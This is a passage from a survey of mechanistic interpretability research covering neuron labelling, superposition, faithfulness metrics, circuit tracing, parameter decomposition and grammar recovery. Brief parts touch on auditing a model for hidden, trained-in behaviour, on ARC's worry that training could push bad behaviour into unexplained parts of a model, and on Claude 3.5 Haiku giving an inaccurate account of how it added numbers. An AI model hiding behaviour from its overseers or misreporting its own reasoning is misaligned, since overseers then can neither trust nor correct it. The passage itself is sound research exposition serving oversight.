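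The agents' other two results are harder to explain away. In one, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have repaired. In the other, agents used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They could hardly have done that with loose or mistaken descriptions, but their success shows only that a description covers what excites the neuron most, not everything that excites it.

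All of these numbers come from one model, and how it routes tokens might help explain them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent to their expert. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models comes from sorting the tokens first. The same may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, but nobody has checked.

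The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used in its work. People want interpretability for situations nobody has anticipated, so descriptions fitted to familiar text should also be tested on gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns it can only have learned from the prompt. A neuron that reliably represents "Colorado" in news articles might do something else in a jailbreak.

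### What counts as one job

Researchers disagree about neurons partly because they count a neuron's functions in different ways. *NeuronScope* (2026) looks at the texts that make a neuron fire most strongly, and treats many neurons as polysemantic because those texts fall into several unrelated groups. Shone and Dunlap look instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 that fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely.

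Counting by outputs is justified because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, whatever makes it fire. Later layers therefore can't distinguish passwords from scripture using that neuron alone. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes another old objection, that each layer might use its own code.

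To learn what the model is reading, though, one still needs the inputs that activate a neuron. Knowing only that a neuron promotes "John" is a poor basis for an alarm about password cracking. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing what a model does. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that developers had hidden in a model by further training. Neurons are therefore useful for some jobs and second-best for others, much as the DeepMind team found for autoencoders, but unlike autoencoders they need no extra training.

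Nanda has objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. In the MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarises, Nanda calls the work interesting but says it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University says in the same article that the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Hilton replies that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models, but he uses a different standard from the one behind Cammarata's 90%.

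These comments appeared three weeks before the companion paper, so "hunch" no longer fairly describes the evidence as a whole. Potts's second point has held up better. A person can know what each of a hundred neurons does without knowing what they compute together, and Cammarata himself says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Where superposition might remain

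A model's neurons could be readable even if superposition is real. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a model that is using its full capacity to overlap features in the residual stream but not in its neurons. One reason is that the stream is far more crowded. GPT-3's 96 layers have about 4.7 million neurons, which all write to the same 12,288 dimensions of the stream. If even a small fraction of those neurons write distinct concepts, the concepts have to overlap. Each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so features need less compression there.

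Linsefors also thinks that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the overlap saved. The final reason is an experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights into simple pieces and found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward blocks than neurons. If the network were packing extra features into its neurons, there should have been more active pieces than neurons. The experiment covers only one small model, and the count is reliable only if their way of splitting the weights is right.

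If Linsefors is correct, Goodfire's results and the two-dimensional example are compatible, because they apply to different parts of the model. Researchers would then need something like a dictionary for the stream, even if they never used one for neurons. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, seems to expect this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes feed-forward blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable, but wants other tools for the stream and for attention. One of these tools looks for features that occupy several dimensions instead of one. For a rabbit in an image, it finds a small space in which the ears and the face have different positions, whereas a sparse autoencoder would list them as separate entries.

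For grammar, attention is the larger gap in a neuron-by-neuron explanation. Someone could in principle label all 18 neurons in the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues traced, but the information that the subject was plural reached the verb through an attention head. Attention heads have no neurons to label, and they read from the residual stream, where features are most likely to overlap.

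## How much of a model's computation current descriptions explain

Whichever parts researchers choose, they must also say how much of the model those parts account for. Published figures range from less than 0.01% to 98%. Much of this gap arises because the figures count different things, and the highest ones come from a measure that is easy to misread.

### Converting lost performance into training compute

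Deleting part of a model raises its loss. Loss recovered, the measure Greenblatt criticised, is the share of that increase avoided by replacing the part with a description of it instead. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. It rises to 10 when a researcher sets the whole residual stream to zero at a middle layer, but only to 2.2 when the researcher substitutes an autoencoder's reconstruction. The score is (10 − 2.2)/(10 − 2.0), or 97.5%.

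That score looks nearly perfect mainly because a model with an empty residual stream predicts very badly. If removing a less important part raises the loss only to 2.4, a description of that part that leaves the loss at 2.2 scores 50%, although the model predicts exactly as badly as before. Bushnaq points out that readers can't calculate how much the loss rose from the percentage without the original loss and the baseline, which papers don't always report.

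Training compute is a more meaningful scale. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs. For models that divide their compute well between size and data, it implies roughly

$$L(C) = 1.69 + kC^{-0.154}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $k$ is a constant. The 1.69 is a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In the example, the intact model is 0.31 above the floor and the model with the reconstruction is 0.51 above it, 1.65 times as far. To do that much harm by cutting the training budget, one would have to divide it by $1.65^{1/0.154}$, or about 25. A description that recovers 97.5% of the loss can therefore leave a model that somebody could have trained with 4% of the compute.

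The exact factor depends heavily on the curve used. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI refitted data from the same study and got a floor of about 1.82 and a steeper slope, which raises the factor from 25 to more than 60. Nanda raised this difficulty about Bushnaq's estimate, though the damage isn't small on either curve.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and others at OpenAI, expressed an autoencoder's effect on GPT-4's loss in terms of training compute. With a 16-million-entry autoencoder inserted at one layer, GPT-4 avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss that zeroing the layer would cause, but it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq knew of no better result when he made his estimate.

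Compute is an imperfect scale too. GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted may have the same loss as a smaller GPT-4 but be bad at different things. Bushnaq therefore suggested that researchers talk to the altered model to find out how it is worse. He also noted that a researcher can easily get a perfect score by offering the network's own neurons as the description, because the reconstruction then has no error. Gao, replying to him, proposed measuring explainability separately, by asking whether people can state when each entry becomes active.

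### Why the same error is worse in a larger model

Bushnaq regards a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 as far more serious than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the two are equal on a linear scale. A model gets its first large improvements from common patterns, such as which words are frequent, while later improvements are small and require many more internal mechanisms.

He makes the same point about KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If researchers destroyed 95% of the circuits in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, its predictions might change a lot. If they did the same to GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still get the most common tokens roughly right, so the divergence could be modest. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why the same amount of error can mean more lost structure in a better model.

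This affects the results from inneratom-ai, which held the rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons each of 23 models needed. By Hoffmann's formula, a 2.9% rise is like cutting training compute by a third when the loss starts at 3.0, and by two-thirds when it starts at 2.0. The fixed limit is therefore more lenient for better models, yet the larger models still needed more neurons. The number rose twentyfold in Gemma 3, about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite, where the largest model was four times the size of the smallest. The increase would probably be steeper if the limit were a fixed share of compute.

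### Addition on a clock

Very small networks avoid some of these problems because researchers can check every possible input. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers the best-known example, a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113.

The arithmetic is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. One way to do this is with angles. The 9 is at 270 degrees and the 5 is at 150, which add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus the 60 degrees that correspond to 2. The network uses circles with 113 positions. Its embedding represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ sets how far around the circle one step goes. Attention and the neurons then combine the two numbers according to the identity

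$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

The sum is needed because a single circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

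This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network, and few people would have guessed, before looking inside, that it used any. The account showed that the neuron layer produced products of cosines, but it didn't explain how neurons that only replace negative numbers with zero could multiply.

### What compact proofs exposed

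Trying to prove how accurate a network is can reveal such gaps. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and count the right answers, which requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use some fact about the mechanism to cover many pairs at once. If the supposed mechanism is wrong or incomplete, the proof will either fail or guarantee much less accuracy than the network has.

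Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a list and tried 102 proof strategies on them. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was leftover errors with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel in practice, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. Over several steps, this can make the guarantee useless.

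*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to the missing step. It studied a close relative of Nanda's network, which averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of multiplying them. The average points in the direction halfway between the two, at an angle $\theta = w(a+b)/2$. The network needs twice that angle, and the neurons supply it through an integral:

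$$\int_0^{2\pi} \max(0, \cos(\theta - \varphi))\,\cos(2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2\theta)$$

Each neuron has its own angle $\varphi$. The neuron computes the first factor, and its output weight supplies the second. The sum of the neurons' contributions approximates the integral, just as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues could then bound the difference between the neuron layer's output and the formula without checking every pair.

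A network with a couple of hundred thousand weights and one simple task had therefore seemed largely solved for nearly two years before anyone could explain what this kind of neuron layer was doing. The 95% figure accurately measured how well the formula fit the network's output, but a formula can fit well while an intermediate step remains unexplained. The later result also concerns only one of two known algorithms for the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that modest changes in architecture determine which one a network learns.

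### Who gave a drink to whom

Exhaustive checks are not feasible for a real language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 of its 144 attention heads.

The first group of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. At the word "to", four more heads use that information to make later heads attend less to "John". Three heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also contains two heads that make the right answer less likely, for reasons that were unclear, and eight backup heads that do some of the copying if a researcher switches off the main three.

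To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences. The intact model scored "Mary" 3.56 points above "John" on average. With only the circuit's heads intact, the gap was 3.10 points, or 87% as large. All the feed-forward layers, a large part of the model that the circuit does not explain, were still running normally in this test.

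They also devised a harder test. If the circuit contains everything relevant, switching off some of its heads should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is present. This was roughly true for randomly chosen sets of heads. But when they searched for the sets where the effects differed most, they found large differences, so the circuit was incomplete by their own standard.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) later questioned the 87% by showing that such scores depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model, including choices that may seem minor. Researchers can replace an activation with an average or with its value from a different sentence, and they can cut out whole heads or only particular connections between them. A circuit that looks faithful under one choice can look much worse under another, so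 the score reflects the removal method as well as the circuit.

Another test changes the sentences so that both names appear twice. A rule that suppresses the repeated name then has no name left to choose. Nainani and colleagues reported in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that GPT-2 often handles such sentences anyway. It reuses all the heads in the circuit, with some additional connections between them. The list of heads was therefore still correct in a situation Wang and colleagues had not studied, but their description of what the heads do wrongly predicted that the model would fail.

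### Attribution graphs and the boxes marked "error"

Finding the 26 heads took months of work on one type of sentence. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 to try to produce a circuit for almost any prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than GPT-2.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using a large dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder also has such a dictionary but reconstructs a single activation. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. Replacing all the blocks with these features produces a replacement model. In Anthropic's tests on a smaller model, the replacement model built from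 the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

That is wrong too often to trust on any particular prompt, so the researchers add a correction. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between its output and the features' output at each layer and position, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation at the values the original model used. The result, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. Because the patterns are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a sum of contributions, and the researchers can draw these effects as a graph from the input tokens to the answer.

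For "36+59=", the graph shows two routes. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, Haiku wrongly said that it had carried the one, the method taught in schools.

The error nodes guarantee exact agreement on the prompt however bad the features are, so this agreement doesn't show that the graph is complete. An error node has arrows going out but no explained arrows coming in. If much of the influence on the answer passes through such nodes, the graph leaves out much of the computation. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that information moved from "36" to the end of the sum, but not why a head attended to "36". Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) later addressed this by splitting a head's attention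 score into contributions from pairs of features.

Lindsey and colleagues said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A quarter is respectable for a general method, but the figure depends on what the researchers found satisfying and which prompts they chose. Arora and colleagues have since built circuits from the model's own neurons. These circuits need no error nodes in the feed-forward layers because they use the neurons directly instead of approximating them, though someone still has to describe what each neuron does.

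### Checking a graph against a known answer

Nobody has an independent account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works to compare with the graph, so Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small and a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly explained in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues found neurons that lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones, whatever the starting year.

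Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features. The resulting replacement model matched GPT-2's output token 59% of the time, similar to Anthropic's results. The researchers drew the graph for the 1711 prompt and identified the features that most influenced the top ten answers. They then tried about a hundred starting years and recorded which years each feature promoted.

The features looked right when judged by the texts that activate them. The one with the most influence on "18" responds to later years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output was odder, because it raised the scores of late years almost regardless of when the war began. It would promote 62 even for a war that started in 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and it favoured end years from about 10 to 30. The researchers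 also unexpectedly found features for odd and even numbers.

Hanna and colleagues found neurons that compare years over the whole range, but some of the transcoder's features seem to ignore the starting year, and others seem to cover only a short stretch of years each. A dictionary trained to use few features at a time might well divide a general mechanism into special cases. But Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, which would favour ones that matter around 1711. It also measured each feature's effect in isolation, whereas the features act together in the model. The replication supports the claim that attribution graphs find relevant parts of a mechanism. It also shows that two sound methods can divide the same mechanism differently, even in a model as small as GPT-2.

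### Networks with fewer connections

Transcoders leave errors because they approximate a network whose computations are hard to separate after training. Researchers can read circuits directly from the weights of the weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI trained in 2025, so they don't need an approximation that could introduce errors.

Gao and colleagues' account of how a model closes a string in Python shows how detailed these descriptions can be. The model must close the string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found has 12 nodes (neurons and other individual activations) and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer produces one signal that is active on any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of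 the string, where it determines which mark the model chooses.

When Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, the model still did the task well. When they removed only the circuit's few nodes, it performed badly. Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads was less precise, because each head is itself a large calculation. However, Gao and colleagues only partly explained a more complicated circuit, which keeps track of a variable's type.

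These tests show that a circuit is complete for one task, to within a chosen loss. Their results can't be added up into a figure for the whole model, because the same 12 nodes may do other things on other text and nobody has a list of all the tasks a language model performs. Even with such a list, most of the model's computation might lie in how the circuits interact. The 2026 finding that people can explain many individual weights in sparse models gives a way to count what has been explained without choosing tasks, but it applies only to models that few people would want to use.

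### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks and divides the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq gives a reason for preferring this, using a hypothetical model that stores a thousand animals in a space with only fifty dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of the model's circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to size, whether the large thing is an elephant, a house or an economy.

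A dictionary has to describe the activations as either animals or attributes. If its entries are animals, the elephant circuit is easy to read but the size circuit has a thousand small connections. Using attributes makes the size circuit easy to read but gives the elephant circuit fifty connections. Putting both sets in one dictionary doesn't help, because each set alone already adds up to the whole activation. Either set could reconstruct the activations perfectly, so loss recovered wouldn't reveal a problem. Bushnaq proposes finding the circuits first and then seeing which directions each one reads.

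A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units here, since this model can't represent an elephant separately from the attributes elephants usually have. Bushnaq replied that some circuits are devoted to particular combinations of attributes, and that a reader who knows only the attributes would find those circuits very hard to recognise. He expects such cases to be common in language models, but that is a guess.

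A version of the method from 2025, called stochastic parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Piece $c$ looks for the direction $v_c$ in its input and writes the direction $u_c$ to its output. For each input, a small network estimates the importance $g_c$ of every piece, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

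$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 could end up at any strength, including zero, and the model's output should barely change. Training also penalises high importances, so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary.

The random strengths make the test stricter than one that deletes all the unimportant pieces together. For example, if two unimportant pieces cancel each other out, removing both does no harm but removing only one does. The 2026 version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied to a four-layer language model goes further and looks for the most damaging combination.

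Training makes the pieces add up to the original weights, so in one sense the description is complete from the start. That alone explains nothing, just as listing a network's own neurons would explain nothing. The description's usefulness depends on how few pieces each prompt needs, how much of its performance the model keeps with only those pieces, and whether a person can say what each one does. Researchers have partly answered these questions for small models, but nobody has yet used the method to account for a model near the size of GPT-4.

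### How 90% and 0.01% can both be true

The percentages reported for these methods have different denominators, and none of them measures the share of a model that people understand.

| Work | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and others at OpenAI, GPT-4 | 98.2% | The rise in loss from zeroing one layer, which the autoencoder avoids |
| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | 95% | The variance in the network's output scores |
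| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 87% | The average preference for the right name, with feed-forward layers intact |
| Goodfire, GPT-2 Small | 59% | Tokens on which the replacement model agrees with the original |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts for which the researchers found the graph satisfying |
| Cammarata, Qwen3-32B | About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job |

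Cammarata's figure of 90% is far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. The same year, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron in a one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. He also uses a different standard, counting a neuron with small related offshoots as having one main job. Nobody has applied all three standards to the same model, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from the tools, the models or the change in standard.

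Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% refers to the inner workings of leading models. According to Newsroom America, he also thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The figure comes without a method, but the two men could plausibly both be right.

The share of a model that researchers have explained depends on whether they count neurons or connections. Suppose a model has two layers of 10,000 neurons each, and researchers have good labels for 18,000 of the 20,000. They can say they know what 90% of the neurons do. But if they have worked out what 5,000 of the 100 million possible direct connections from the first layer to the second contribute, they have explained only 0.005% of the connections.

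Counting every connection exaggerates how much is left to explain, since many connections are close to zero and others follow a common pattern. Counting neurons understates it, because knowing that one neuron detects "Colorado" and another detects tornadoes does not tell someone what the model does with a report of a tornado in Colorado. Tigges and colleagues come closer to measuring this kind of understanding, because their descriptions have to substitute for a neuron's activations. But they replaced only one neuron at a time. Replacing every neuron at once could cause errors to build up from layer to layer, and they do not claim that the model would still work.

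Hilton demands more than labels because of how ARC, where he works, hopes to use explanations. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from an explanation of the model, then train the model to lower that estimate. Any gap in the explanation would be dangerous, because training could lower the estimate by moving the bad behaviour into the part left unexplained. His group has not explained even a 432-parameter network to this standard, so it's not surprising that he puts the explained share of a leading model close to zero.

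Cammarata's count is more relevant than Hilton's to someone who wants to find the neurons involved in a strange answer. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure with its own labelling study. Hilton's number will be harder to test until somebody defines a hundredth of a percent of a model's inner workings.

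## Recovering a grammar from models trained on artificial languages

Researchers have no known correct description of a model trained on ordinary text to check their explanations against, so some invent a language instead. They write down its rules, generate many strings from them, train a network on the strings alone, and try to recover the rules from the network. If the result differs from the original rules, either the network learned something else or the method failed, and the researchers can run further tests to find out which.

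In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out that artificial languages have a second advantage, which is that textbooks contain algorithms for parsing them. To show how a network performs a task, researchers need an algorithm to compare it with, and nobody knows one for most of what large models do.

### A language with four rules

A formal grammar is a finite set of rules for producing strings. Its terminal symbols appear in finished strings. Its nonterminal symbols stand for phrases, and the rules replace them until only terminals are left. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces a single nonterminal, whatever surrounds it. Here is one with four rules, in which S is both the only nonterminal and the starting point:

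$$S \to (\,S\,) \qquad S \to [\,S\,] \qquad S \to S\,S \qquad S \to x$$

One string it generates is "([x]x)":

$$S \Rightarrow (S) \Rightarrow (SS) \Rightarrow ([S]S) \Rightarrow ([x]S) \Rightarrow ([x]x)$$

If each rule also has a probability, the grammar determines how likely every string is.

Suppose a network has to predict the symbol after "([x". It could be a closing square bracket, another x or a new opening bracket, but not a closing round bracket, because the square one is still open. After "([x]", a closing round bracket is possible and a closing square one is not. The network therefore has to keep track of all the open brackets, in order. Ten levels down, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sequences of open brackets. The grammar sets no limit on depth, so a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can't recognize this language. Languages that a finite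 automaton can recognize are called regular.

### What would count as getting it back

If a network has learned this language perfectly, researchers might produce a description that accepts exactly the same strings. They might also show that the network's internal states match those of a known parser, for instance that its activations after "([x" encode a round bracket and then a square one. At most, they could hope to write down the four rules.

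Different grammars can generate the same strings, so testing which strings the network accepts can't show which grammar it follows. The four rules can build "xxx" in two ways, by grouping either the first two symbols or the last two. Another grammar uses a second nonterminal T, with the rules S → T S, S → T, T → (S), T → [S] and T → x. It generates the same language but allows only one grouping. The network's activations might show which grammar it follows, if they represent two of the x's as a phrase. The network might also follow neither grammar and just keep a list of open brackets, which is enough to tell legal strings from illegal ones.

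### Automata from recurrent networks

The earliest successes were with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a single list of numbers called the state. Such a network resembles an automaton with an enormous number of states, so researchers looked for ways to merge those states. One method from 1996 did this by dividing the range of each number into intervals. When Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried it on their networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), the extracted automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

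Weiss and colleagues' own method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a language from a teacher, which tells it whether particular strings belong to the language. When L* proposes an automaton, the teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it is wrong. A trained network can easily classify single strings, but it can't confirm an automaton, since there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's states, and searched for strings on which the two automata disagreed. They ran the network on each such string to see which automaton was wrong. If it was the L* automaton, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. If it was the rough one, they split one of its groups.

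The method worked very well on small regular languages, recovering each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further experiments on randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. However, it isn't guaranteed to be right, and in one case it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network badly.

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on balanced brackets, a language that no finite automaton can recognize. With each counterexample, L* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. When they looked for counterexamples by testing random strings instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three. A series of automata that each add one level strongly suggests a recursive rule, but a person still has to notice the pattern and write down the rule.

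Transformers are harder to treat this way because they have no single state that they update after each symbol, and every position can attend to all the earlier ones. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) notes that the methods for recurrent networks don't readily carry over. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) nevertheless extended L* to transformers trained on regular languages, extracting Moore machines, which are automata that give an output in each state. When a transformer had learned its language, the extracted automaton was small and described the transformer faithfully. Such an automaton describes what the transformer does with a string, but not which heads or neurons are responsible.

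### Phrase structure inside GPT-2

Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside transformers trained on context-free grammars. They wanted grammars that are harder to parse than brackets, where each closing bracket has an obvious partner. Their hardest grammars have seven levels, with only three symbols at each level below the root. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. The resulting strings consist of hundreds of 1s, 2s and 3s, and almost any short stretch could belong to several phrases. English has milder cases, such as "the complex houses", where "houses" could be a noun or a verb.

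The textbook way to parse such strings is dynamic programming. The algorithm fills in a table of which nonterminals could have produced each stretch of the string. It works out the entry for a long stretch from the entries for the shorter adjacent stretches that make it up. In the bracket language, "[x]" can come from S and so can "x", so by the third rule "[x]x" can too.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on these strings, and the trained models usually completed new strings correctly. They then used linear probes on the last layer to identify the nonterminals above each symbol in the tree. For the hardest grammar and a model with a modern way of encoding word order, the probes were 94% accurate just below the root, 95% in the middle of the tree and 100% at the bottom. Probes on a randomly initialised network were 69%, 45% and 71% accurate at the same levels. A probe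 can evidently identify many nonterminals from the text alone, but training the model accounts for a large part of the accuracy, especially in the middle of the tree.

The models stored the information about a phrase at or next to its last symbol, the earliest point at which a model reading from left to right could have it. At symbols that end a phrase, the models also attended more to the end of the neighbouring phrase than was average for that distance. In "[x]x", this would let the model use, at the final x, what it had computed at the closing bracket. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models do something similar to dynamic programming, though they can't tell which of its exponentially many versions.

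One of their comparisons weakens the argument from attention. They trained another model whose heads always average over a fixed number of preceding symbols, so they can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. On the hardest grammar, its predictions were closer to the true probabilities than those of the original GPT-2 design (a KL divergence of 0.0011 against 0.0046), and probes recovered the nonterminals at least as well. The best model, which has flexible attention and encodes relative distance, had a divergence of 0.0004. Attending to the ends of phrases may therefore help, but a network can learn most of the language without it.

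Allen-Zhu and Li trained the probes on the correct tree for each string, so they could use them to confirm that a model's states matched a known grammar but not to discover an unknown one.

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) describe a procedure that discovers rules from data instead of from a network. Each training string is labeled with the symbol at the root of its tree. If "ab" and "ca" come from the same nonterminal, they make each label more or less likely to the same degree. The procedure groups pairs and triples that have similar effects on the label probabilities, treats each group as a nonterminal, and repeats this one level up.

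Parley and colleagues used this procedure to predict how the number of training examples needed would grow with the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary. Convolutional networks and transformers both fit the prediction. This is indirect evidence that the networks infer rules in a similar way. Parley and colleagues call that a conjecture, since another method might need the same amount of data. The networks also had to identify the root symbol of a complete string rather than predict the next symbol.

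### A fractal predicted in advance

A probe for nonterminals tests whether a model contains the labels a linguist would use. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started instead from the information required for perfect prediction. They generated their data with hidden Markov models, machines that move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol with each move.

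In one simple example, the machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. Someone who doesn't know where in the cycle it is begins with a probability of one third for each position. Suppose the next digit is a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer should now believe, with probability two thirds, that a random digit comes next, and with probability one third that the fixed 0 does. If a second 1 follows, it must have been the random digit, and the observer knows exactly where the machine is. In general, the update is

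$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the list of probabilities for the hidden states and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other one. The $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a machine called Mess3, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, which gave the researchers a specific prediction to test. They trained a four-layer transformer on strings from Mess3, used linear regression to map its 64-number activations to the correct beliefs, and found the fractal. It was absent early in training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed to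 a single point when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

Shai and colleagues used a second machine to test whether the network represents beliefs or only its next-symbol predictions, which have much the same geometry for Mess3. In the second machine, many different beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs closely (an R² of 0.95) and those between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). This result required combining activations from all the layers, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between beliefs.

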